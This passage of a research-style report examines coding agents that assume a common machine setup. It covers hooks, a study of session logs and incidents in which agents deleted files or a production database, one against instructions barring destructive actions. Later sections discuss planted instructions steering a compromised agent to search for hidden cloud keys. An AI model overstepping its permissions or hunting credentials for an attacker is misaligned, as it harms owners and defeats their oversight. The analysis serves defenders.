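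The project can also declare which package manager it uses, so that the wrong one stops with an error. Corepack does this with a field in the project's `package.json` file, although it doesn't check npm unless the owner sets it up to. Node.js included Corepack up to version 24, but since version 25 owners have had to install it separately. The script that pnpm publishes also stops installs with the wrong tool. These checks apply in any harness and catch mistakes by colleagues as well as agents. They work only if the agent sees the error, though, and the agents that piped their test output through `tail` show how it can go unnoticed.

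The only evidence for hooks and wrappers that enforce a package manager is practitioners' descriptions, and none of these practitioners counted how often agents used the wrong tool before and after adding them. The nearest measurement is of *ContextCov* (2026), a system that uses a language model to turn the rules in a context file into executable checks. It checks some rules by intercepting commands as the agent runs them and others by inspecting the code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that ContextCov achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The gain is substantial, but the figures cover many kinds of rule, so they don't show how well the checks enforce a package manager.

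None of these package-manager checks would have saved the orders. An example hook from Anthropic would have, because it blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. But it would also block thousands of harmless deletions, and it wouldn't block `find tests/data/ -type f -delete`, which would destroy the same files. A more precise hook could resolve each path to its real location and block deletions outside the project folder. Unlike a line in a context file, this check would protect against links the owner has forgotten.

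### Looking first and asking the user

Agents can inspect a setup without any preparation by its owner, and in tests by Engländer and colleagues, prompts that asked agents to explore led them to use more of what they found. Inspection can also add few tool calls. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests itself. It used about two more tool calls than when it was given a correct command, and about as many as when it was given the outdated one.

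Some facts, however, are hard to discover. Without the warning in its context file, Claude Code would have had to run opshin's tests to learn that they were slow. This suggests that a 20-minute test run or a key folder outside the project is much more worth recording than the package manager, which any agent can identify by checking the lockfile. Recording the package manager mainly helps agents that don't check. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend including only what the agent needs and can't find in the README.

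Asking the user can reveal facts that inspection would not, but only if somebody is there to answer. In some of McMillan's unattended sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question instead of code, so those sessions produced nothing to score. An owner who leaves an agent working overnight may prefer that, when it is unsure, it make a reasonable guess about how to install something but refuse to delete anything.

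A Claude Code hook can allow a command, block it, or make the harness ask the user to confirm it, so asking doesn't depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty. The owner can require confirmation for deletions and let installs proceed, since a mistaken deletion would do more harm. But the prompt has to include the unusual fact. If the harness asked the shop's developer to confirm `rm -rf tests/data/*`, the developer would probably agree, because the command appears to delete old test data. A prompt showing that the files were in `/srv/shop/orders` would give the developer a reason to stop.

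## Records and incidents from everyday use

In experiments, researchers choose what is unusual about the machine, so their results can't show how often agents go wrong on the machines people have. Logs of ordinary sessions and the code that agents submit to real projects are better evidence of this, although nobody collected them to study whether agents assume a common setup. For the most damaging mistakes, the main evidence is what the owners of the affected machines have published.

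### Developers' objections in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, using logs that the developers had made public. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% took place in code editors with a built-in agent, and the rest used command-line agents such as Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 read each whole session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. It had to quote the conversation as evidence for each episode. In a second pass, the same model discarded episodes that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two human experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode and why, sometimes with more than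 one label. The table shows the labels closest to substitution.

| Label | What it covers | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | The agent broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | The agent misread the code, the state of the system or its technical behaviour | 11.56% |
| Operational execution error | The agent issued a faulty command, such as one with a wrong path or one unsuited to the operating system | 2.87% |
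| Premature action (a cause) | The agent acted before it had gathered enough facts about the project | 11.11% |
| Default-driven override (a cause) | The agent's default won out over a stated constraint | 2.44% |

These are shares of the episodes, not of the sessions, so the first figure doesn't mean that agents broke rules in 38% of sessions.

Most of the constraints that agents broke were unrelated to the user's machine. For example, agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or turned a small database change into a full migration. GPT-5.4 classified 73.68% of these episodes as failures to follow instructions and only 4.91% as the result of a default. Even the defaults were often coding habits, such as adding safety checks to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal. An agent can also substitute a common setup for the user's own without breaking any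 stated rule, because few users mention which package manager they use.

Wrong diagnoses are closer to substitution, but the category is still much broader. In one episode, a build failed because of warnings in particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same warnings. The agent was wrong about the project, but it had not mistaken an unusual setup for a common one. Premature action caused 41.01% of wrong diagnoses, more than any other cause. These cases make up just under 5% of all episodes and include wrong guesses about the cause of a bug as well as any wrong guesses about the setup.

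The clearest substitution that Tang and colleagues describe is in their small category of operational errors. A developer asked an agent to deploy the latest code. The agent's first command joined two steps with `&&`, which works in the Linux shell Bash, but the machine was running a version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, that rejects `&&`. The developer reported the error, and the agent ran the steps separately. Although Windows is common, a Windows machine can still count as unusual here because so many published commands are for Bash.

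That mistake cost very little because the command failed at once. Among operational errors whose resolution was visible in the log, agents corrected about 20% without an objection from the developer, compared with 3% across all kinds of episode. (The paper's text gives the 20% as a share of all operational errors, but its table implies only about 45 self-corrections in the whole study, which is too few for that.)

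Operational errors also tended to recur. When two neighbouring sessions in the same project both contained an episode, an operational error in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first had one. This pattern is consistent with a cause in the machine, which stays the same between sessions, but doesn't prove it, because the developer and the agent often stay the same too.

Counting only episodes where a developer objected misses some kinds of error more than others. A developer may delete a stray `package-lock.json` without comment or never notice it. Mistakes that the agent fixes before the developer replies usually go uncounted too. Developers catch broken rules more easily because they are likely to watch for something they have just told an agent not to do. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures these violations more completely than small errors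 that developers fix quietly.

The second pass may also have removed some substitutions. It discarded about 1,200 candidate episodes because the claim depended on project facts missing from the quoted evidence. Many of those claims may have been wrong, but an unusual setup is the kind of fact that could be missing. The true share of substitution among agents' mistakes could therefore be well above or below any figure in the table.

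Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes in the logs fell relative to the number of messages developers sent. Wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while the share involving broken constraints grew. Agents may have become better at reading projects, although the mix of agents and developers in the sample also changed over this period.

In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only time and trust, and in another 8.44% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those involved agents that exceeded their authority, for instance by rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. In one of the 11, an agent downgraded core packages in an environment for training models. The agent may have been changing the machine to match the setup it expected, but the description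 is too brief to tell.

The worst accidents may be missing from the sample. Tang and colleagues collected session logs that developers had published on GitHub, and about 72% of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves its logs inside the project folder. An agent that deletes a project folder may therefore delete the record of the session too.

### Libraries in submitted code

Studies of submitted code don't depend on anyone complaining. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, submitted them to 1,832 popular projects in four programming languages. The researchers looked for new import lines, which bring a library into a file, and new dependencies, which are libraries added to the project's official list of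 requirements.

Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of pull requests, or 21.8% excluding libraries that come with the programming language. They added a new dependency in only 1.3%. When an agent imports an external library without adding it as a dependency, the project presumably already has it. The gap between 21.8% and 1.3% therefore suggests that an existing codebase leads agents to follow the project's own choices.

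The agents also used 3,988 distinct external packages, 948 of them in Python, whereas each of the models that Twist and colleagues tested on separate Python tasks used fewer than 40 libraries. The researchers suggest that a real project's context encourages broader use. That is plausible, but hundreds of projects with different purposes need more libraries than one set of short exercises, so the variety would exist even if each agent only copied what it found in the project. Such copying would be good, because the agents wouldn't be substituting other libraries for the project's own, and it would agree with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents almost always followed existing code.

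Agents might also add few dependencies for other reasons. Many pull requests make small changes that need no new ones. The researchers also point out that agents often struggle to install packages and resolve conflicts between them, so some may not try.

The 1.3% may also be too low. In TypeScript and JavaScript, only 9 of 7,480 pull requests added any dependencies, but those 9 added 95 in total, an average of more than ten each. A method that caught newly created dependency lists but missed single lines added to existing ones would produce figures like these. The researchers searched fragments of changed files for text patterns, and they acknowledge this could miss some cases. They also say much of the variety in new dependencies came from a few pull requests that created entire projects, where the agent had no existing code to follow.

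Even when existing code keeps an agent to the project's own setup, the agent may still assume a common setup elsewhere on the machine. The researchers ignored lockfiles, so they could not have noticed an agent using npm in a pnpm project. Pull requests also contain only the changes an agent submits, not the commands it ran or the files it deleted elsewhere. For example, the shop's developer could accept a good pull request for the date library and still have lost the live orders.

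### The 48,218 files behind Windows junctions

The published accident most similar to the shop's lost orders happened in September 2026. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The project analysed historical data on stock options, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

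A developer asked an agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

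The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were from the old copy. The rest included files in the `.git` folder, which holds the project's local version history. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had already finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The mirror's folder contained junctions that led to the original files, but the agent apparently assumed that everything it could reach through the folder belonged to the mirror. On Windows, the command `dir /AL /S` lists the links in a folder and its subfolders along with their destinations, and would have quickly revealed the problem. The script could also have checked each file's real location and deleted only files inside the mirror.

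According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place and deleted the files beyond them. SC Media UK reports that the agent failed to recognise the junctions as links. But the agent might instead have recognised them and written code that handled them badly, which would make this a programming error. Someone would have to read the session log from before the deletion to tell which happened. Substitution is more likely, but not certain.

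All the published accounts depend on the developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original post is no longer online, and SC Media UK relies on TechRadar. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

### The storage volume at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a public post. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the agent was Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it ran into mismatched login credentials. To fix the problem, it deleted a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted the database, in nine seconds.

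Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply, which TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* quotes. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, the test version of the service. By Crane's account, staging and production shared that volume. The recent backups were also on it.

Teams commonly keep test data and customer data apart, and the agent acted as though PocketOS did. Before deleting the volume, the agent could have checked which versions of the service used it, which would have shown that it held customer data.

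Part of the account of the PocketOS incident depends on the agent's own explanation, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution for that reason. A model asked to explain a mistake can give a convincing reason even if it had nothing to do with the original command. The order of events fits the explanation, since the agent set out to repair a test system and destroyed a live one, but only the session log could show whether the agent had seen that the two systems shared a volume.

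The assumption also explains only part of the accident. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive actions without permission. The deletion would still have been wrong, though far less harmful, if the volume had held only test data. Tang and colleagues would presumably have counted the episode as a broken constraint, which shows how a case of substitution can be recorded under another category.

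PocketOS had also misunderstood its own setup. The agent used an access token (a kind of password for programs) it had found while working, and The Verge reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions of this kind. The company therefore couldn't have warned the agent about this danger in a context file. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days later.

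### Deletions that had other causes

In August 2026, Claude deleted 700 GB from developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory. The case resembles substitution but was not an instance of it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains that agents kept leaving unwanted files in `/tmp`, Linux's usual folder for temporary files. Guillemot asked Claude Fable 5 to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to review the script for safety. The harness judged the work risky and switched it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.

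凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Opus 4.8 then tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` and the home directory, and the script passed. To clean up the test's temporary files, the model reused a variable (a named slot that holds a value) that still contained the path of the home directory. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process, but had already lost a week's work.

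The agent assumed that the variable pointed to its temporary files, but it pointed to the home directory. Printing the variable before the deletion would have exposed the mistake. Describing the setup in a context file would not have helped, because the same error would have destroyed the files on an ordinary machine. The home directory was where any agent would expect it to be, and the test had just identified it correctly.

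Guillemot's first post, which Campbell (2026) shared on Mastodon, gives a different version. Claude tested a sandbox (a barrier meant to contain a program's actions) by running `rm -rf` on the home directory, and the sandbox failed. In this version the agent relied on its own unfinished code rather than on an assumption about the user's setup, so the case still doesn't count as substitution.

It is harder to tell from press reports whether the user's setup contributed to a second deletion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and called the error a typo. If it was a typo, the setup did not cause the deletion.

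Several other accidents involved the way Windows command lines handle punctuation. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) reports one from February. A user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders. The script put a backslash before its quotation marks. In some command lines, this makes a quotation mark ordinary text, but it did not when PowerShell passed the command to `cmd`, an older Windows command line. A lone backslash in a Windows path means the top of the current drive, which would explain why the command emptied the user's F: drive.

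This is a borderline case. The agent applied a rule from other command lines, like the agent that used `&&` in PowerShell. But the user had asked for PowerShell, so the agent knew which command line it was writing for and probably got the rule wrong. The faulty script alone doesn't show whether the agent didn't know PowerShell's rule or substituted one from another command line. Either way, it could have displayed the finished command before running it. The `&&` mistake wasted only a moment because PowerShell rejected the command, but this command was valid and disastrous.

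In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user blames the loss of about 300 GB on a similar mixture of PowerShell and `cmd`, and lists faulty quotation marks or paths as a possible cause. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports the loss of a whole C: drive because Google's Antigravity agent misread the path of a project folder. In both accounts the agent seems to have produced a faulty path, and neither diagnosis depends on the machine being unusual.

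*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes another unusual machine. The user had moved the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders from the C: drive to D:, which had more space. Codex was supposed to move some source code to D: as well, and about 240 GB of the user's files disappeared. An agent that expected personal folders to be on C: might treat D: as spare storage. That would be substitution, but the report doesn't prove that the unusual setup caused the loss.

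Agents may be especially dangerous on Windows because they learned their habits from Linux commands, and the quotation-mark failures fit that explanation. But Windows users may also have less protection when something goes wrong. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach, doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows. If the same mistake does more damage on Windows, Windows users will report more disasters even if agents make no more mistakes there.

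### Missing rates and the comparison with people

These accidents show that an agent can destroy valuable files by following an unexpected link or misjudging what a disk contains, but not how likely that is. Estimating the likelihood would also require a count of the times agents did similar work safely, and nobody has published one for clean-ups on machines with junctions or shared volumes.

The reports are also a biased sample. News sites will repeat the story of a developer who loses 48,000 files, but not of one who finds an extra lockfile, and companies may prefer to keep their losses private. Counting news stories would therefore exaggerate the share of substitutions that end in disaster and still miss many disasters.

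Tang and colleagues analysed logs of 20,574 sessions and found 11 episodes of lasting damage, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. Most of the 11 involved agents that exceeded their authority, and the study doesn't record how many machines had unusual setups, so it can't show whether people who have relocated their folders face a higher risk than anyone else.

The accidents also don't show that agents are worse than people. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a Railway customer reports deleting a production volume on 13 April 2026, apparently without an agent's involvement. The customer's database wouldn't start because it had two volumes attached at the same location, and the customer deleted the wrong one while trying to fix the conflict.

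A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent because the customer had made it through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs control the service. The 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made through its website. A person or an agent who knew about the recovery period but not the exception could easily mistake a permanent deletion for a reversible one.

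To compare people and agents fairly, researchers would need to give both the same jobs on the same machines and count successes as well as accidents. They would also have to decide which people to test. A machine's owner usually knows where its folders lead, although the shop's developer had forgotten the link to the live orders. A contractor on the first day of a job knows as little about the machine as an agent does, so they might be the better comparison.

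## Arguments over whether an unusual setup protects its owner

If a compromised agent looks for the shop's cloud keys in `~/.aws`, finds the directory empty and gives up, the keys remain untouched. Security engineers have long asked how far a defender can rely on an opponent's ignorance, and whether an owner should count on the agent giving up is a new form of that question.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

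The classic case against relying on an unusual setup for protection comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as given in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that an army should be no worse off if the enemy steals the system. The army has to hide only the key, a short piece of information that its correspondents can change whenever they like. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

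The shop's cloud keys are good secrets by this standard because, if a thief copies them, the developer can cancel them and issue new ones within minutes. The folder's location is a worse secret because changing it requires the developer to update the environment variable and every script that mentions the old path. Moving the folder also doesn't stop a thief from using keys they have already copied.

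The mathematician Claude Shannon restated the principle in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". To the objection that code-breakers often don't know the system, Shannon answers that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because anyone who uses a system must expect an enemy to discover it. He also says that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. A code-breaker who doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced a message can give each type a probability and work from there. The location of the shop's keys is likewise a small extra key, and its strength depends on how many places a thief would consider and how likely each one is.

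*Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the same idea to ordinary computers. It advises that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". It also recommends several layers of defence, since any one may fail, and says that breaking in should take more effort than it is worth to an attacker. Under this advice, the developer can still keep the keys in an odd folder, but they should stay safe even if a thief learns where the folder is.

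### When secrecy helps the defender

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy much more than programmers do. He used the example of a pit covered by leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but anyone who has got past it or heard about it will walk around it. Hiding therefore works best when attackers make few attempts, learn little from each and don't tell one another what they learned. A defender can recover some of the benefit by digging several pits or moving them between attacks.

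Attacks on computers usually don't meet these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to its protected parts, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. This would deter an attacker who had only one copy, but an attacker with many copies can try each route until one works and then publish it.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, turns the argument into two questions, which are how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

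| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The location of the shop's keys is like a military secret, because posting it online would help a thief and wouldn't prompt a helpful stranger to suggest a better folder. The developer therefore has a good reason to keep it private, but that doesn't make the hiding place secure.

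The CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, argues that cryptographers accept secrets but choose carefully which ones to rely on. A random key is a good choice because its owner can use different keys in different places and can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess one. No such calculation is possible for a hidden design. Navies have to rely on secret routes because they can't protect troopships with encryption. The shop's developer has alternatives, so the military comparison is a weak justification for relying on an unusual folder.

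The security researcher Dave Aitel raised a different objection to Swire's model. Aitel (2004) wrote on the Full Disclosure mailing list that attackers rarely experiment on a victim's computer, because they can study their own copy of a program and reset it as often as they like. Swire had answered that an attacker may lack continuous access to a program running on someone else's system. Both points apply to agents. An attacker can install the same agent on their own computer and refine a malicious instruction until it works, but can't test it on the developer's machine, with its unusual folder, before the real attack.

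That would help the developer more if a wrong guess did the thief any harm. A trespasser who falls into the pit is stopped, while an agent that tries to open a missing folder gets an error message and can try another command a second later, so it can make many attempts in one session. The Shostack + Friends Blog objects that Swire's model depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, which is hard to estimate. That could vary greatly between agents, since one might read the error and stop while another might respond by searching the whole home folder.

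Swire notes that hidden surveillance holds up better than a pit under repeated attacks, because attackers can trigger a camera without learning that it exists. The developer could copy this by leaving fake keys in `~/.aws` and setting an alert for any attempt to use them. A thief who assumed a common setup would then try the keys and alert the developer. But the developer's own agent might make the same assumption during an upload and set off the alert.

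### Cal.com's decision to hide its code

The old argument returned in April 2026, when Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, stopped publishing its source code after five years. Pumfleet's *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet argues that finding a flaw used to take an expert a long time, but now anyone can have an AI search public code systematically, so publishing the code has become "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Competing AI security products had also found different flaws, which left the company with no single reliable account of what was safe. Pumfleet admits that closing the code is an imperfect solution and hopes to reopen it one day. A separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, remains open.

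Pumfleet's example was a 27-year-old flaw that an AI found in the BSD kernel. The news site It's FOSS reports that the flaw was in the OpenBSD operating system, that Claude Mythos helped find it, and that it has since been patched. The example supports both sides, because the flaw survived for 27 years in code that anyone could read, but an AI then found it in time for the developers to fix it. It's FOSS also notes that Cal.com's live service already differed considerably from its public code. Attackers who read that code were studying a partly different program, so closing the code may have hidden less than the announcement implies.

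Discourse (2026), which has published the code of its forum software for 13 years, replied that it would keep doing so. AI tools can attack a program without its source code, and a web application sends much of its code to the user's browser anyway. In Discourse's view, hiding the rest mostly reduces the number of well-meaning people who can check it. Discourse grants that closed source provides some obscurity, but calls that obscurity "brittle" because code leaks and attackers can learn a lot by probing the running system.

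The company supports this claim with its own AI scans, which examine hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that handle incoming requests, one at a time. For each suspected flaw, an agent must write a test that demonstrates the problem in a working copy of Discourse, and only flaws demonstrated this way reach a human. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues found this way. Discourse estimates that a full scan would cost $2,000 at retail prices but about $50 through a subsidised subscription.

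These figures also support Pumfleet's premise, since an attacker could have scanned the same public code for the same price. They show that defenders can use the tools too, but not that defenders will finish first, and Discourse concedes it can't guarantee that. A company that keeps its code closed can scan it too, and loses only the help of outsiders. Discourse says it has seen no evidence in 13 years that openness made it less secure, but it has no closed version to compare against, and for most of that time AI could not find flaws this cheaply.

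By July the balance may have moved a little towards attackers. PentesterLab (2026) still held its earlier view that AI gave defenders the edge, but warned that AI had made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks. The time between the release of a fix and someone working out the flaw behind it was shrinking quickly. This matters for open projects because they publish their fixes. Discourse can update every forum it hosts within hours, but a community that runs its own copy is exposed until it installs the update.

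Aitel's point about rehearsal gives Cal.com its best argument for keeping its code private. Aitel mentions web applications as one of the few targets that attackers have to study on somebody else's computer. Publishing the code lets attackers run their own copy and test it unseen. Without the code, they have to probe the live service, where the company has some chance of noticing and blocking them.

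Discourse suspects that companies really close their code because of competitors, argumentative communities and nervous investors. That may be true, but *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the security and business effects of disclosure as largely independent, so a company can have good reasons of both kinds. The news site FOSS Force dismisses the decision to close code as security through obscurity. That description is accurate, but how long the obscurity would delay attackers is a separate question.

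The two companies may be in different positions. According to Swire's 2004 model, disclosure helps defenders most when many outside users have to install the defences and the information can't be sent only to the friendly ones. These conditions fit software that thousands of communities use, some on their own servers, better than a service that one company can patch by itself.

Neither company's argument helps the shop's developer much, because hiding code is different from having an unusual machine. All of Cal.com's customers depend on the same program, so an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against all of them, while knowing where the shop keeps its keys helps against only one machine. Discourse's main argument for openness doesn't apply either, since outside experts can repair a flaw in public code but can't improve a folder by knowing its name. Most importantly, outsiders can only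 send requests to the servers that hold Cal.com's code, while a compromised agent is already on the developer's machine with permission to read its files.

### Differences that need not be secret

An unusual machine may resist some attacks even if everyone knows its setup. For example, a malicious script that joins its commands with `&&` will fail in a version of PowerShell that rejects `&&`, even if the owner announced the version in advance. This kind of protection is called diversity, meaning differences between systems that stop one attack from working unchanged on all of them.

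Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building diverse computer systems*, took the idea from biology, where variety makes populations more robust. They proposed randomising details of a program that don't affect what it is supposed to do. A later design, described by Cox, Evans and colleagues in *N-Variant Systems*, needs no secrecy. It runs several versions of a program on the same input and watches for differences in behaviour. The versions differ so that an input which takes over one of them should make the others behave differently, exposing the attack. To succeed, an attacker has to take over all the versions at once with a single input, even if the attacker knows exactly how they differ.

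Software diversity became a public controversy in 2003, when Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and several other security specialists published a report on Microsoft's dominance, arguing that when nearly everyone runs the same software, one flaw can expose nearly everyone. Schneier later objected in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that this argument understates the downside of diversity, because one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people with less expertise. The shop illustrates the problem on a small scale, since its developer created an unusual arrangement, forgot part of it, and left the live orders reachable from a test folder.

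Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, suggest a compromise that preserves the savings from shared expertise: everyone uses the same software, but automated tools vary its details. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) warn that software diversity is not a complete solution, because nobody can reliably measure how effective it is.

An unusual setup protects a machine only because most other machines are alike. If 95% of developers keep their keys in `~/.aws`, a thief can write a fixed script for that folder and ignore the rest, but if everybody moved their keys to `~/work/keys`, the thief would change one line. This protection also depends on attacks taking a lot of work to adapt. When PowerShell rejected `&&` in one of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent ran the steps separately once the developer reported the error. A compromised agent could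 adjust in the same way for a thief, without a programmer rewriting the attack for each victim. The design by Cox and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on attackers being unwilling to tailor their attacks.

### How many guesses a moved folder costs

Security engineers measure a secret in bits. A secret with *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. If an attacker tries them one at a time without repeating any, the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the average number of guesses is

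(2ⁿ + 1) / 2, or about 2ⁿ⁻¹

A random 128-bit key would take about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses. At a trillion guesses per second, that is around five billion billion years.

Suppose instead that the developer has moved the keys to one of ten equally plausible folders. Their location then has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and finding them takes 5.5 guesses on average. An agent could try all ten folders in a few seconds. The stolen keys might give a thief control of the shop's whole cloud account, so hiding them this way falls far short of the standard that an attack should cost more than it gains.

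Real hiding places are weaker still, because people tend to choose the same ones. If half of all developers who move their keys pick one popular folder and the rest are spread evenly over nine others, the location has only 2.6 bits of entropy. A thief who starts with the popular folder needs 3.5 guesses on average. Language models are trained on a lot of text about where people keep things, so they are probably good at ordering such guesses.

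A more obscure folder name would be harder to guess but would give no more protection from an agent that can list the disk. If the developer named the folder with 32 random hexadecimal characters (128 bits), guessing the name would be hopeless, but listing the parent folder would reveal it immediately. An agent could also search files for text that looks like a key, or print the environment variable that gives the folder's location.

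The protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent looks. If a compromised agent searches beyond the default folder with probability *q*, and a search always succeeds, the keys survive *k* independent attempts with probability

(1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 30%, the keys survive one attempt 70% of the time but five attempts only 17% of the time. If *q* is 90%, they survive a single attempt only 10% of the time. The five-attempt figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. A model that always stops at the empty default folder will keep failing, at least until its maker releases a version that searches further.

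An empty default folder also makes it more likely that the keys are somewhere else. Suppose that of 1,000 machines, 900 have keys in `~/.aws`, 50 have them elsewhere and 50 have none. An agent that finds `~/.aws` empty is on one of the last 100, so there is a 50% chance that the machine has keys elsewhere. Because a cloud account is so valuable, an agent that weighed the odds correctly would keep searching.

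A thief also doesn't need the agent to be curious, because the planted text can tell the agent to search. In one test by Engländer and colleagues, an agent told to find a planted file and run it nearly always did. The models in that test were not under attack, and some models may refuse a request to collect keys, but a refusal would not depend on where the keys are.

Owners can't expect agents to stay bad at searching, since the same habit of inspecting the machine keeps an agent from deleting live orders.

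### Written descriptions and access limits

Context files pose the same problem more directly. A line in AGENTS.md that gives the location of the keys prevents failed uploads, but it also reveals that location to anyone who reads the file, which removes all 3.3 bits of secrecy.

How much this helps an attacker depends on what they could already do. A compromised agent that is free to search the disk saves only a command or two, so the owner gives up little in exchange for working uploads. The risk is greater if the context file is in a public code repository, as many are. Then someone with no access to the machine can read the location and plant an instruction that names the exact folder, which would work even on an agent that never searches. The developer could avoid this by putting the location in a personal instruction file outside the repository. The choice of pnpm can go in the public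 file, since it is of little use to a thief.

Limiting the agent's access can avoid most of the trade-off. Scarfone and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the rights it needs, to limit the damage from a compromise. They also recommend placing an intermediary between users and sensitive information to enforce access rules. They wrote this long before coding agents existed, but the advice applies easily to them.

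In the shop, the agent could run under its own account, with no permission to read the key folder. A small upload program under the developer's account would hold the keys and accept finished versions of the shop. The developer would use the context file to tell the agent to use the upload program. The file could even include the location of the keys, because a compromised agent that tried to open the folder would get an error. This meets Kerckhoffs's standard, since the developer could publish everything about the setup except the keys.

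Limiting the agent's permissions also protects the live orders from an honest mistake. If the agent's account could read the orders but not delete them, an attempt to clear the test data through the forgotten link would leave the orders intact, whether the agent had assumed the folder was ordinary or was following a thief's instructions. The owner wouldn't have to remember the link or hide it.

Access limits don't prevent misuse of the powers an agent needs for its job. A compromised agent could still use the upload program to publish a malicious version of the shop, unless somebody approved each upload. Whoever compromised the agent could also read the orders, since the agent has access to them.

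Limits on an agent also have to match the user's actual setup. PocketOS hadn't realised that the access token its agent found could delete a storage volume. Safeguards written for common setups may not cover unusual ones, and Scarfone and colleagues exclude highly specialised servers from their guide partly because those servers have unusual configurations. They add that people often find ways around inconvenient controls. A developer who gives the agent full access after a third failed upload loses the protection those limits provided.

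Once the limits work, the developer has little security reason to keep the keys in an odd place. If the limits failed, the folder might delay a thief by a few guesses, so it has some value as an extra layer. But the developer has to account for the exception with every new tool, colleague and agent, and Scarfone and colleagues put simplicity first in their list of principles because complexity causes many security problems.

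## Evidence from attacks that met unfamiliar systems

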